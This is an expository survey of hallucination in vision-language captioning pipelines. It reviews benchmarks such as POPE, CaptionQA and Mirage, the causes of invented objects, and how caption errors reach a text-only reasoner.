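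Models do much better with a small part of the picture, scoring between 76% and 81% accuracy with only the lower right quarter visible. Lan and colleagues take such results as a sign that high scores overstate how closely models look at the object in question. This experiment alone is weak evidence for that, since answering no every time gives 50%, and a large object such as a dining table may extend into the visible quarter.

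In more telling experiments on individual objects, Lan and colleagues took questions about objects that were present and blacked out exactly those objects' pixels. The models still answered yes in 67% to 94% of cases. The outline may still make an object recognisable. When they covered the whole rectangle around the object, which hides the outline, the models answered yes in 44% to 84% of cases.

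Finally, they used an image editor to replace the object with an unrelated one in 117 pictures, so that the correct answer was always no, and checked the results by hand. LLaVA-1.5 said yes in 63% of cases, Gemma-3-12B in 50% and the other four models tested in 27% to 37%. On ordinary questions about absent objects, LLaVA-1.5 had said yes about 4% of the time. The edited pictures are harder because the scene still fits the missing object, as a baseball field fits a glove. POPE's adversarial version tests for this weakness but picks its absent objects from statistics for the whole collection, so they may fit the particular scene much less well.

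### Questions about attributes

POPE tests only for hallucinated objects. In *H-POPE*, Pham and Schott (2024) also test for hallucinated attributes by adding a second tier of questions about the colour, material and shape of objects that are present. They ask two questions about objects and four about attributes for each picture. They choose false attributes at random, by frequency or by co-occurrence, as POPE does for objects, and add a fourth method that takes the attribute from something else in the same picture. For example, if a photograph shows a green tree and a road sign of another colour, they ask whether the road sign is green. A model that merely detects green somewhere in the picture will wrongly answer yes.

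With random false attributes, InstructBLIP answered 85.8% of the object questions and 72.2% of the attribute questions correctly. A newer version of LLaVA than Li and colleagues tested scored 80.9% and 66.6%. When the false attribute came from elsewhere in the picture, accuracy on attributes fell to 64.1% for InstructBLIP and 64.8% for LLaVA. In Pham and Schott's results, this setting was clearly the hardest only for InstructBLIP, although they call it the hardest for all their models. LLaVA scored about the same, 64.5%, with attributes chosen by co-occurrence.

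The bias towards yes did not carry over to attributes such as colour and material. In the random setting, InstructBLIP answered yes to 37% of the attribute questions, compared with 55% of the object questions.

Attribute labels are also harder to get right than object labels. In one example from Pham and Schott, a model answered that a fence was made of metal, not iron. The answer counted as wrong because the label was iron, although a text-only reasoner would lose little information if it read "metal" instead.

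MME, an older test, also has yes-or-no questions about colour, count and position. Each picture comes with one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. One of MME's scores gives credit only if the model gets both right, so a model that always answers yes scores 0%.

### Why a good score does not certify a captioner

In POPE, the tester names an object and the model only has to check whether it is in the picture. A captioner chooses which objects to mention, and its choice depends on the text it has already written as well as on the picture. *TGIF* (2026) describes POPE's design as isolating a model's use of the picture from its captioning habits. This is useful for testing how well a model sees, but the builder of a caption pipeline also needs to know about the habits, because they help determine which false objects reach the reasoner. For a similar reason, *HALC*, which presents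 a way to correct text as the model writes it, argues that POPE doesn't suit such methods and proposes a variant.

The difference shows when researchers give the same model both tasks. In the experiments by Bendre and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 said yes to about 6% of POPE's absent objects under greedy decoding. When it described MSCOCO pictures freely, also under greedy decoding, 50.0% of its captions contained an invented object. The models that Lan and colleagues tested scored 94% to 98% on POPE, but between 27% and 47% of their free descriptions on the AMBER test contained a hallucinated object. AMBER has different pictures and covers more types of object, so the tasks are not perfectly matched. Much of the gap is the effect of length again, but a reasoner that reads the whole description is exposed to every false object in it. (Li and colleagues did find that two models' captions and answers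 about the same objects mostly agreed.)

POPE is closer to how pipelines like *Be My Eyes* use a vision model, since the reasoner can query the model about particular details. But the precision measured on POPE would not apply to these pipelines, because exactly half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present. In POPE's adversarial version, InstructBLIP answered yes for 93% of present objects and 45% of absent ones, and 68% of its yes answers were correct. If a reasoner queried it about plausible objects of which only one in ten was present, the same rates would make only about 19% of its yes answers correct.

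A model can also score higher than another on POPE but lower on broader questions about pictures. Li and colleagues compared three models on the A-OKVQA and GQA datasets, and on POPE questions built with SEEM for the same datasets. On A-OKVQA, MiniGPT-4 had a higher POPE F1 than LLaVA, 72.5% to 66.6%, but scored lower on the dataset's own questions, 38.7 to 50.5. On GQA, it was slightly ahead on POPE, 67.1% to 66.6%, and behind on the dataset's questions, 42.2 to 47.6. LLaVA's POPE scores were again about those of a model that always says yes. Li and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from training, since MiniGPT-4 had learned to follow instructions only from image captions, while LLaVA had learned from 158,000 examples that included complex questions about pictures.

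## Why do captioners describe things that are not there?

A captioner can invent an object by misreading the image. For example, TopDown, a 2018 captioning model, described an animal lying on the ground as a cat. It can also follow its language prior and add a word because similar sentences usually contain it. Better vision should reduce misreadings, but a model with good vision can still follow its language prior.

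### Telling the two causes apart

Rohrbach and colleagues separated the causes by training two extra models. An image classifier estimated from the picture alone how likely each of the 80 MSCOCO object types was to be present, and a language model predicted each word of a caption from the preceding words alone. If the classifier also gives an invented object a high probability, the captioner probably misread the image. If the language model ranks the word near the top of its predictions, the captioner was probably following the language prior. Rohrbach and colleagues call these two kinds of agreement image consistency and language consistency.

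One example is the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork," written for a picture with no fork. The classifier predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table from the picture. The language model's top three predictions for the last word of the caption were fork, spoon and bowl, so the fork probably came from the wording of the sentence. This evidence is indirect, because the captioner could have reached the same word another way.

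Rohrbach and colleagues removed parts of TopDown one at a time and compared five versions. The full model invented an object in 10.8% of its captions, and the two worst versions did so in 25.7%. The more often a version invented objects, the more its errors resembled the language model's rather than the classifier's. During training, one version's errors went from resembling the language model's to resembling the classifier's. Rohrbach and colleagues conclude that captioners learn to write fluently before they learn to use the picture. The comparison covers only variants of one small model, so it can't show how much each cause contributes in current systems.

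Later experiments on vision-language models also point to the language prior. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 images, then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was there. It answered no about 10% of the time, and object detectors usually didn't find the object either. Misreading the image can't easily explain these cases on its own, since the model gave a better answer about the same image when asked directly.

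Chen and colleagues sorted invented words by their likely source. They replaced the image with a blank grey one, kept the caption, and checked whether the model still predicted the invented word at the same point. If it did, the word probably came from the language prior. If the prediction changed, the image played some part, although the language prior may have contributed too.

### Common objects and their usual companions

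Language priors reflect what was common in the training data. Li and colleagues suspected that vision-language models invent objects that are frequent in MSCOCO, because much of the models' training data was built from its photographs. To test this, they calculated the fraction of invented objects in each image that were among the ten most frequent MSCOCO types. If a model invented three objects and two were on that list, the image scored two thirds. They averaged these scores over all images to get the hit ratio.

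In the four models tested, 42% to 55% of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent object types. If the models had invented all 80 types equally often, the figure would have been 12.5%. For the 30 most frequent types, the share was 67% to 75%.

Li and colleagues also found that in images containing a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the invented objects were among the ten types that most often appear with dining tables. Those ten probably overlap with the most common objects overall, since people and chairs appear almost everywhere. Co-occurrence also doesn't prove that the language prior is responsible, because a vision component trained on the same photographs could learn to associate tables with chairs too.

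The words that come before an invented object show a more direct link to language. Rohrbach and colleagues found that 20% to 50% of invented objects were furniture, depending on the model, and that all but one model invented dining tables most often. The words "sitting" and "top" often came before the table, as in a person sitting at a table or an object sitting on top of one. "Kitchen" often came before an invented sink, and "laying" before an invented bed.

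The training text may itself describe things that are not in the image. Li and colleagues point out that most of the models they tested were trained on long image descriptions and conversations written by text-only language models. InstructBLIP, which was trained on shorter texts from public datasets, hallucinated the fewest objects, but this may be because its captions were very short.

### Why inventions gather late in long descriptions

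Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, measured how the share of inventions rises in the course of a description. They used 1,500 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, which averaged about three sentences each:

| Sentence | Share of object mentions that were invented (%) |
|---|---|
| First | 4.1 |
| Second | 6.8 |
| Third | 9.7 |
| Fourth or later | 17.9 |

Other studies found the same pattern with different models. *IKOD* (2025) reports that in eight models, invented objects came on average between 4.8 and 21.8 percentage points later in the description than real ones. Sun and colleagues found it in 16,000 hand-labelled InstructBLIP captions. In Chen and colleagues' tests of six models, a randomly chosen invented object came later in its description than a randomly chosen real one about 80% of the time. Position alone therefore identified invented objects almost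 as well as the best method they tested, which uses the model's internal activity and scored 81%.

One explanation is that the image may receive a smaller share of the model's attention as the caption grows. Attention is the set of weights a model gives to the image and the text so far when it writes each word. *IKOD* found that attention to the image was lower for invented objects than for real ones, but only by 0.1% to 9.7%, depending on the model. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that the image's share of attention was no better than chance at identifying LLaVA-1.5's inventions. A related attention measure did well in Chen and colleagues' tests. But when they deleted the sentences before an object, the measure's score changed, and they attributed about 93% of that change to the object's new position. The measure may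 therefore mostly reflect how late a word appears in the caption.

Zheng and colleagues argue that captioners invent objects because of the context that builds up in a long description. They tested three models on 500 MSCOCO images. In one experiment, they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area. In another, they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for other details. Invented objects appeared earlier in the descriptions in both experiments, and earlier still when the prompt contained more sentences. Zheng and colleagues think a model tries to give a complete description without repeating itself, so once it has used up the objects it recognises, it adds likely ones.

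The cropping experiment is better evidence against length as an explanation, because the other experiment adds sentences, which also makes the text longer. But cropping can cut through objects and make them harder to recognise.

Context can also cause snowballing, where one invented object makes another more likely. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that removing invented objects from the second sentence of a description led to fewer invented objects and more real ones in later sentences. Rohrbach and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they blocked TopDown from naming absent objects. Where the ordinary model had written an invented word, the next word differed between the two versions 47.3% of the time. In some captions, an invented cat led to an invented chair, or an invented dog to a frisbee.

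Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation, the order in which models mention objects. Models tend to mention large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, later. When they asked models to mention the smallest and least obvious objects first, invented objects appeared much earlier, and position became a far less reliable sign that an object was invented. The size of the effect varied between models.

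This result is hard to explain by length alone, or by a long build-up of context, because the model invented objects when it had written little. It fits the idea that models make more errors once they go beyond what they recognise easily, which in an ordinary description happens towards the end. The snowballing experiments show that earlier errors add to the problem, but none of these studies measures how much each cause contributes.

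Ending a description earlier avoids some invented objects but also loses information. Han and colleagues' method ends a description at the first sentence that is little more probable given the image than given a blank input. This cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained an invented object from 21.9% to 10.9%, but also made the descriptions about half as long.

### Describing an image that does not exist

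The most extreme test of the language prior is to remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading commercial models about images without attaching any. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the nonexistent image without expressing doubt or noting that the image is missing. In a mirage, the whole image is imaginary, not just one object in it.

The Phantom-0 test set has 200 questions about images that are not provided, ten in each of 20 categories that include medical scans, handwriting, birds, paintings and satellite views. One question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The models tested all date from 2025 and included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these. GPT-5 also graded the answers, counting as a mirage any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

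All the models produced mirages, on average for more than 60% of the questions. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction common in tests of such models, to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. These figures come from the interfaces that software developers use. The companies' chat products detected the missing image more often, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" raised their mirage rates to similar levels.

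The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail. If an upload failed in a caption pipeline, the captioner could produce a similar description, and nothing in the text would show that the image was missing.

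Asadi and colleagues also tested whether medical mirages tend to show disease. They told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked for a description and a final diagnosis, 200 times for each of five types of image: chest X-rays, brain scans, heart tracings, tissue slides and photographs of moles. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common answers, but diseases together were more common. They included urgent conditions such as melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The test covered only one model, and asking for a diagnosis may itself encourage the model to name a disease.

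Models can also score well on visual tests without the images. Asadi and colleagues gave four models only the questions from six such tests, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Guessing explains part of this, since most of the questions offer a few fixed answers. But a small text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays beat the leading models on held-out questions, and beat radiologists on them by more than 10% on average, so the wording of the questions and answers must have revealed a great deal.

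When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests. On one, MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subject categories, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. They suggest that a model uses more hidden cues in the questions when it answers as if it had an image. They didn't examine the model's internal workings, so the added instruction may have lowered accuracy in some other way.

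A model may also answer mainly from the text even when it has the image. You can't tell this from the output alone, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the one the same model gives without the image. It also tests whether the model's internal activity can be used to tell mirage-like answers from others.

### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training lowers a model's loss, a number that is higher when the model gives the correct answers a low probability. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best possible model that ignores images has a slightly higher loss than the best model that uses them, and the difference is

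$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and *I* is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, the difference is close to zero, and training barely favours a model that uses the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so models never learn how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues propose that in these cases a model answers about the image that would most likely accompany the question. They add that people tend to collect medical images because the images show something noteworthy, which would explain the bias towards disease.

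Their remedy, TIDE, first trains the model to match questions with the right images. It then shows the model each training question with the right image and with three invalid ones: a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The model learns to answer when the image is right and decline when it is not. Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten models in 15 training runs. Before training, the models gave mirage answers for 45% to 88% of the invalid test images. Afterwards, they did so for 3% to 18%.

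Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they trained four times, shows where the method works best:

| Response | Before (%) | After, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage, blank image | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Mirage, wrong image of another kind | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Mirage, wrong image of the same kind | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Declined although the image was right | 2.6 | 14.8 |

The last row shows the main drawback, which varied from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs. One run with another model, InternVL3-8B, reduced mirages to 2.9% but made the model decline 44.3% of valid questions. The mirage rates are probably too high, because the AI judge flagged more answers than human reviewers did. The reviewers still ranked the versions they checked in the same order as the judge.

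Further experiments support the idea that training data matter. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on valid images only, its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the rate at 77.3%. The model needed training examples of declining to answer when the image was invalid. TIDE didn't measurably improve results on HallusionBench, a separate test of how much models depend on the image, and Ahmed and colleagues treat invented details in a valid image as a different problem. Their method may stop a captioner from describing a blank image, but they don't show that it would prevent invented details like the fork in the broccoli caption.

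### Inventions that fit the scene

Invented objects tend to follow patterns that are common in training data, so they usually suit the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues found that most invented objects appeared in relevant scenes, such as a surfboard on a beach, although two models put a bed in a bathroom. Captioners also tend to invent the same objects repeatedly. When Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts to get descriptions of each image, only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one of the five responses.

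People have similar expectations about which objects belong together, so an overseer who reads only the caption will hardly be surprised if it mentions a fork alongside a plate of broccoli.

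## What happens when the reasoner has only the caption?

The caption is the reasoner's only source of information about the image. If the caption is "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" but the image contains no fork, the reasoner will probably treat the fork as real.

### Why the reasoner cannot recover what the caption lost

A captioner might write that same caption for two photographs, one with a fork and one without. The reasoner's input would then be identical in both cases, so no amount of reasoning could tell it which photograph the caption came from. Information theory has a general rule for this, the data processing inequality. Let *V* be the image, *Q* the question, *C* the caption and *R* the reasoner's answer. If the reasoner's only access to the image is the caption, then

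$$I(V; R \mid Q) \le I(V; C \mid Q)$$

Once the question is known, the answer can't contain more information about the image than the caption does. A larger language model or a longer chain of reasoning may make better use of the caption, but neither can add information about this particular image.

In pipelines like *Be My Eyes*, where the reasoner can ask for more details, *C* stands for the whole conversation. Each reply comes from a model with access to the picture, so it can add information that the first description lacked, but it can also add another invented detail.

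The inequality limits the reasoner's information, but the reasoner can still answer accurately by guessing from general knowledge, as GPT-3 did when it answered that a bedroom's walls were white. *What Makes for Good Image Captions?* (2024) reports an experiment in which the language model LLaMA 2 7B was told to infer the most likely answers to questions about images, without the images or any captions. About 41% of its answers exactly matched the correct ones. But without a caption, a model has no basis for answering the same question differently for different pictures, so its guesses tend to fail when a picture is unusual.

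The caption also leaves out the captioner's uncertainty. A captioner assigns a probability to every word it might write next. For example, it might have given "broccoli" a probability of 98% and "fork" only 40%, ahead of "spoon" and "bowl". Both words appear the same way in the finished caption, so the reasoner can't distinguish the near certainty from the close choice. Passing on the probabilities would help only partly, because a word can also have a low probability when there are several good names for the same object.

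### How an invented cat becomes a fact

In *IC3*, Chan, Myers and colleagues (2023) tried to preserve some of this uncertainty. They took ten different captions of one image from a captioning model and had GPT-3 merge them into a single sentence without access to the image. In the prompt, they warned GPT-3 that the captions came from "possibly incorrect" people and asked it to point out anything it was unsure about.

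For a photograph of a bathroom, three of the ten captions mentioned a cat that wasn't there. GPT-3's merged caption described a small bathroom with a white toilet, a sink and a counter, and added that "there may be a cat present". Chan and colleagues explain that the language model had no basis for rejecting the cat because it could not see the image. The other seven captions were only weak evidence against a cat, since captions leave out much of what a picture contains. The word "may" expresses some doubt here, but other merged captions state invented details as fact.

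Now imagine that a letting agency uses captions like these to answer questions about its flats, and a tenant with a cat allergy asks whether this one is suitable. The cat could lead to a wrong answer in four steps:

1. The captioner asserts that there is a cat. One of the ten captions was "A bathroom with a toilet and sink and a cat", which presents the cat in the same way as the real toilet and sink.
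2. The reasoner uses the cat as a premise and infers that the current tenants keep one.
3. It joins the premise to background knowledge, such as the fact that cat allergens can remain in carpets and furniture for months.
4. It restates the result without the source: the flat is unsuitable because a cat lives there.

The captioner hallucinated a cat in one photograph, but the answer is about the whole flat and its carpets. The background knowledge that the reasoner added is true, which makes the answer more convincing. A tenant who reads only the answer can't tell whether the information about the cat came from a caption or from the landlord.

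A reasoner can apply a true rule to a false premise and get a wrong answer. In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small text-only model to write out its reasoning before answering science questions. One question asked whether two magnets in a picture would attract or repel each other. The model wrote that their south poles were closest, applied the rule that like poles repel and answered "repel". In the picture, a north pole faced a south pole, so the magnets would attract. The model had invented the premise itself, and Zhang and colleagues found that invented premises had misled it in 56% of 50 randomly chosen errors. Giving the model a caption of each image raised its accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.4%, perhaps because general captions rarely mention details like the position of a magnet's poles.

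Merging captions without the image can also produce a combination of objects that no single caption described. If half the captions mention a dog and the other half a cat, the language model may write that the picture shows both, because it can't tell from the captions that both words refer to one animal the captioner couldn't identify. Even so, merging didn't make captions less accurate overall. When people compared merged captions with ordinary ones from the captioning model BLIP, they judged the merged caption more correct in 43% of cases and the ordinary one in 36%, with the rest tied.

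### How often an invention spoils an answer

Many inventions do no harm, because nobody asks about them. An invention spoils an answer only if the caption contains one, the question touches it and the reasoner relies on it. The probability is therefore a product of three factors:

$$P(\text{spoiled}) = P(\text{present}) \times P(\text{touched} \mid \text{present}) \times P(\text{relied on} \mid \text{touched})$$

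The earlier description, with 12 mentions and a 5% error rate, has a 46% chance of containing at least one invention. If a question touches an invention in one out of five descriptions that contain one, and the reasoner then relies on it four times out of five, inventions would spoil about 7% of answers (0.46 × 0.2 × 0.8). All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

The chance that an invented object spoils an answer depends heavily on how people use the pipeline. It rises to 37% if a blind user asks for a summary of the whole scene, because the request involves every object in the description. With a short caption that mentions only three objects, it falls to about 2%, but there are many more questions the reasoner can't answer. If a system stores a description and answers ten unrelated questions from it, the chance that an invented object spoils at least one answer is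 about 38%.

The assumed rate of one in five may be too low for ordinary use, because hallucinated objects usually suit the scene and people tend to ask about things that do. Someone who sends a picture of a kitchen is more likely to ask about the table than about a zebra.

### Answering questions from captions alone

Studies of caption-only pipelines usually measure how often the final answer is right, not how often a hallucination made it wrong. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these studies. It uses 657 images of everyday scenes, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. AI models wrote multiple-choice questions about the images, and a filter removed those that a language model could answer without the image. This left 33,027 questions, about 50 per image. Then 24 vision-language models described the images, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B,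 answered the questions from each description.

GPT-5 answered about 98% of the questions correctly when it had the images. When Qwen2.5-72B answered from GPT-5's descriptions, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower. The table shows this loss for three of the models.

| Captioner | Everyday photographs | Documents | Shopping pages | Robot scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
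| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

These figures probably overstate how much information GPT-5's descriptions lost. GPT-5 helped write and check the questions, which may have raised its score with the images, and some of the loss may come from mistakes by Qwen2.5-72B. The comparison between captioners is more informative, because the same model read all the descriptions. When given the images, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored within 1.1 points of each other, but the scores from their captions differed by 17.2 points. A model's skill at answering questions about images is therefore a poor guide to how useful its captions are to a reasoner.

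*CaptionQA* also partly separates what captions omit from what they invent. Except on yes-or-no questions, the text-only model could choose "Cannot answer from the caption". A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. Declining a question with four options earns 0.30, slightly more than the average for a random guess, and declining one with fewer options earns more. The difference between a captioner's score and its share of correct answers therefore comes from declined questions, and it gives a maximum for the share declined and a minimum for the share answered wrongly. For GPT-5's descriptions of everyday photographs, the score was 88.78% and the share of correct answers was 86.67%. The difference is 2.11 points, so the text-only model declined at most 2.11 / 0.30, or 7.0%, of the questions.

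| Captioner, everyday photographs | Correct (%) | Declined, at most (%) | Wrong, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1 | 18.1 | 10.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 13.3 |

Declined questions mostly reflect omissions. Wrong answers have several causes, including inventions, mistakes by the text-only model, and its guesses on yes-or-no questions, which it had no way to decline. Descriptions from GPT-5, the better captioner, led to about a quarter as many declined questions as LLaVA-OneVision's and about half as many wrong answers. Wrong answers therefore made up a larger share of the failures with GPT-5's descriptions, nearly half compared with about a third for LLaVA-OneVision's. This is worrying because a wrong answer, unlike a declined question, comes without any warning.

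One group of questions tests for hallucination directly, for instance by asking about objects that would suit the scene but are absent. The captioners averaged 85% on these questions, their best result on everyday photographs, and Yang, Liu and colleagues conclude that models are good at avoiding false claims. But a caption can also do well by not mentioning the object, since the text-only model may treat unmentioned objects as absent. A short caption could therefore score well even if the captioner had not checked for the object.

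Longer descriptions helped only up to a point. Increasing caption length from about 20 words to about 320 raised accuracy by 34 points on average. With very short captions of everyday photographs, the text-only model declined to answer 74% of the questions about where things were, a clear sign that the captions had left this information out. Making the detailed descriptions about 50% longer added only 0.35 points. Since longer descriptions also tend to contain more invented details, the extra text may do more harm than good.

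Giving the captioner a list of topics to cover, instead of asking for a very long description, lowered accuracy in 23 of the 25 question categories and by 10.8 points on average across all 25. Yang, Liu and colleagues suspect that such lists push models to make up details, but their figures for GPT-5's descriptions of documents suggest that omission was the bigger problem. Accuracy on documents fell from 89% to 65%, while the reported rate of declining to answer rose from 3% to 24%. In one example, GPT-5 filled in the list like a form, giving much less information than it had in its long description.

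### Training the captioner on the reader's answers

Caption-only question answering can also be used to train captioners. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had a captioner write several descriptions of each image. A text-only model then answered multiple-choice questions from each description, and its share of correct answers became the captioner's reward. To make sure the questions depended on the image, the researchers kept only those that a small vision-language model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it.

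A text-only model answered 11 sets of questions by reading image descriptions from a captioner with 3 billion parameters. Its average score rose from 39.9% to 48.3% after the captioner was trained on about 75,000 images, which matched its score with descriptions from a 72-billion-parameter model in the same family. The score rose from 40.2% to 64.8% on questions about infographics, but only from 22.6% to 23.4% on MathVision, a set of maths problems.

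The large gain on infographics suggests that the training produced fuller descriptions. Xing and colleagues don't report how much of the improvement came from fewer omissions and how much from fewer inventions. The reward discourages both, but only for details the questions cover, so such training could leave many inventions in place.

Rewards based on another model's ratings of the captions worked less well than rewards for correct answers, which gave more stable training. One judge model scored short captions higher, and the captioner's output shrank to little more than the word "description". Another scored long captions higher, and the captioner learned to add passages unrelated to the image. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method of rewarding correct answers to video. However, a captioner trained on the reasoner's success may learn to write answers instead of descriptions.

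### When a pipeline beats a single model

A vision-language model that answers directly has more information than a text-only reasoner, but it may reason poorly. Splitting the task can therefore improve results if the text-only reasoner is better by enough to make up for the information lost in the caption.

*Prism* separates perception from reasoning. A vision-language model describes the image, and a language model answers the question using only that description. Qiao and colleagues tested it on MMStar, a set of questions chosen to require the image. Most of the smaller vision-language models scored higher when GPT-3.5 answered from their descriptions than when they answered directly. Some of the strongest models scored lower, because GPT-3.5 was a weaker reasoner than they were. GPT-4o scored 61% when it did both jobs in separate stages and 61.6% when it answered directly. The 61% includes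 some lucky guesses, because the researchers picked an option at random when the reasoner gave no usable answer.

GPT-4o lost much less here than GPT-5 did in *CaptionQA*. One likely reason is that a captioner in *Prism* can receive instructions about what the question needs, while in *CaptionQA* one general description had to serve about 50 questions. With GPT-3.5 as the reasoner, such instructions raised the score for GPT-4o's descriptions from 48.4% to 54.5%. In these tests of perception, Qiao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a failure of the description, just like a wrong answer, so their scores don't separate omitted details from invented ones.

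The gains are larger on maths and science problems. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RAPID, a system in which a vision-language model passes text to a separate language model, including a caption written for the question and the vision model's own attempt at a solution. The reasoner never receives the image, but it does receive an answer from a model that had it, so RAPID does not test captions alone.

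The researchers also ran ECSO and OmniCaptioner, two earlier methods that pass only a caption to the reasoner. The table compares average scores on seven sets of problems. The vision model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B unless the table gives another, and the separate reasoner is Qwen3-8B. "Trained" means the vision model had extra training in solving such problems.

| System | What the reasoner receives | Average score (%) |
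|---|---|---|
| Original vision model alone | – | 42.0 |
| Original vision model with reasoner | Caption and attempted solution | 47.5 |
| Trained vision model alone | – | 45.9 |
| Trained vision model with reasoner, ECSO | Caption written for the question | 44.9 |
| Trained vision model with reasoner, OmniCaptioner | General caption | 49.5 |
| Trained vision model with reasoner, RAPID without caption training | Caption and attempted solution | 50.5 |
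| Full RAPID | Caption and attempted solution | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B alone | – | 52.8 |

A reasoner given only a caption sometimes beat the vision model working alone. The trained vision model scored 45.9% by itself and 49.5% when it wrote general captions for the reasoner, but only 44.9% when it wrote captions specific to the question. Gou and colleagues suggest this is because vision models have been trained much more on general captions. *Prism* asked for details relevant to the question in addition to a general description of the image, which may be why asking for them helped there.

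The full version of RAPID also trains the captioner by rewarding captions that lead the reasoner to the correct answer. After this training, captions written for the question averaged 53.2%, compared with 51.1% for general ones. The improvement carried over to reasoners not used in the training, so a developer can replace the language model without retraining the captioner. With a 72-billion-parameter vision model and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the reasoner, RAPID reached 58.0%.

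The average hides large differences between tests. Adding the reasoner to the original 7-billion-parameter model raised its MathVision score from 25.8% to 40.4%, but its score on another maths test, MathVista, went from 70.3% to 70.0%. With a stronger vision model of 32 billion parameters, the full method still helped on MathVision but slightly lowered the score on MMMU, a test covering many academic subjects, from 69.0% to 67.8%. These results are consistent with a separate reasoner helping most where the vision model's own reasoning is the main limit.

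Gou and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining errors came from inventions and how many from omissions. When they asked GPT-4o to compare captions from before and after the caption training, it preferred the later ones. But they had told it to favour captions that were both more comprehensive and more accurate, so the result doesn't separate the two problems either. A higher average could also hide new errors. If a pipeline gained ten correct answers through better reasoning and lost three to invented objects, its score would show only a net gain of seven.

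Jia and colleagues give a different reason for separating the two jobs. They argue that the longer vision-language models reason, the more they rely on their own text and the less they rely on the image. They report that having a language model request visual facts as it needs them significantly reduced the number of reasoning steps that the image didn't support. The design still depends on the vision model's replies being true.

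## Does it help if the reasoner can also see the image?

A reasoner that receives the photograph as well as the caption can check for itself whether there is a cat in the bathroom, so the caption no longer limits what it can find out about the image. But a model that has the image may not use it. When a false description contained an answer to the question, early vision-language models mostly repeated that answer, even if they could answer correctly from the image alone. Some newer models are much harder to mislead.

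### The same question with and without a false description

A model that answers wrongly after reading a false description might have misread the image anyway. To rule this out, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked each question twice and gave the model the image both times. The second time, the conversation also contained a detailed description of the image, which ChatGPT had written to support a wrong answer and which was presented as the model's own earlier reply. If the question was about the colour of a boy's blue trousers, for example, the description might call them red. The test, MMHalSnowball, has 4,973 questions.

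The false descriptions lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 71% to 15%. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model of the time, fell only from 60% to 52%. To measure how often a description changes a correct answer into the false one, Zhong and colleagues use the flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly alone but falsely after the description}}{\text{questions answered correctly alone}}$$

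In the numerator, a question is answered "falsely" only if the model gives the wrong answer that the description supports. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered about 3,540 questions correctly from the image alone. After reading the descriptions, it gave the false answer to about 2,770 of those questions, a flip rate of 78%.

| Model | Accuracy, image only (%) | With true description (%) | With irrelevant exchange (%) | With false description (%) | Flip rate (%) |
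|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 89.3 | 65.4 | 15.0 | 78.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.1 | 90.9 | 70.2 | 14.7 | 78.2 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 93.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 | 93.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 20.0 | 71.7 |
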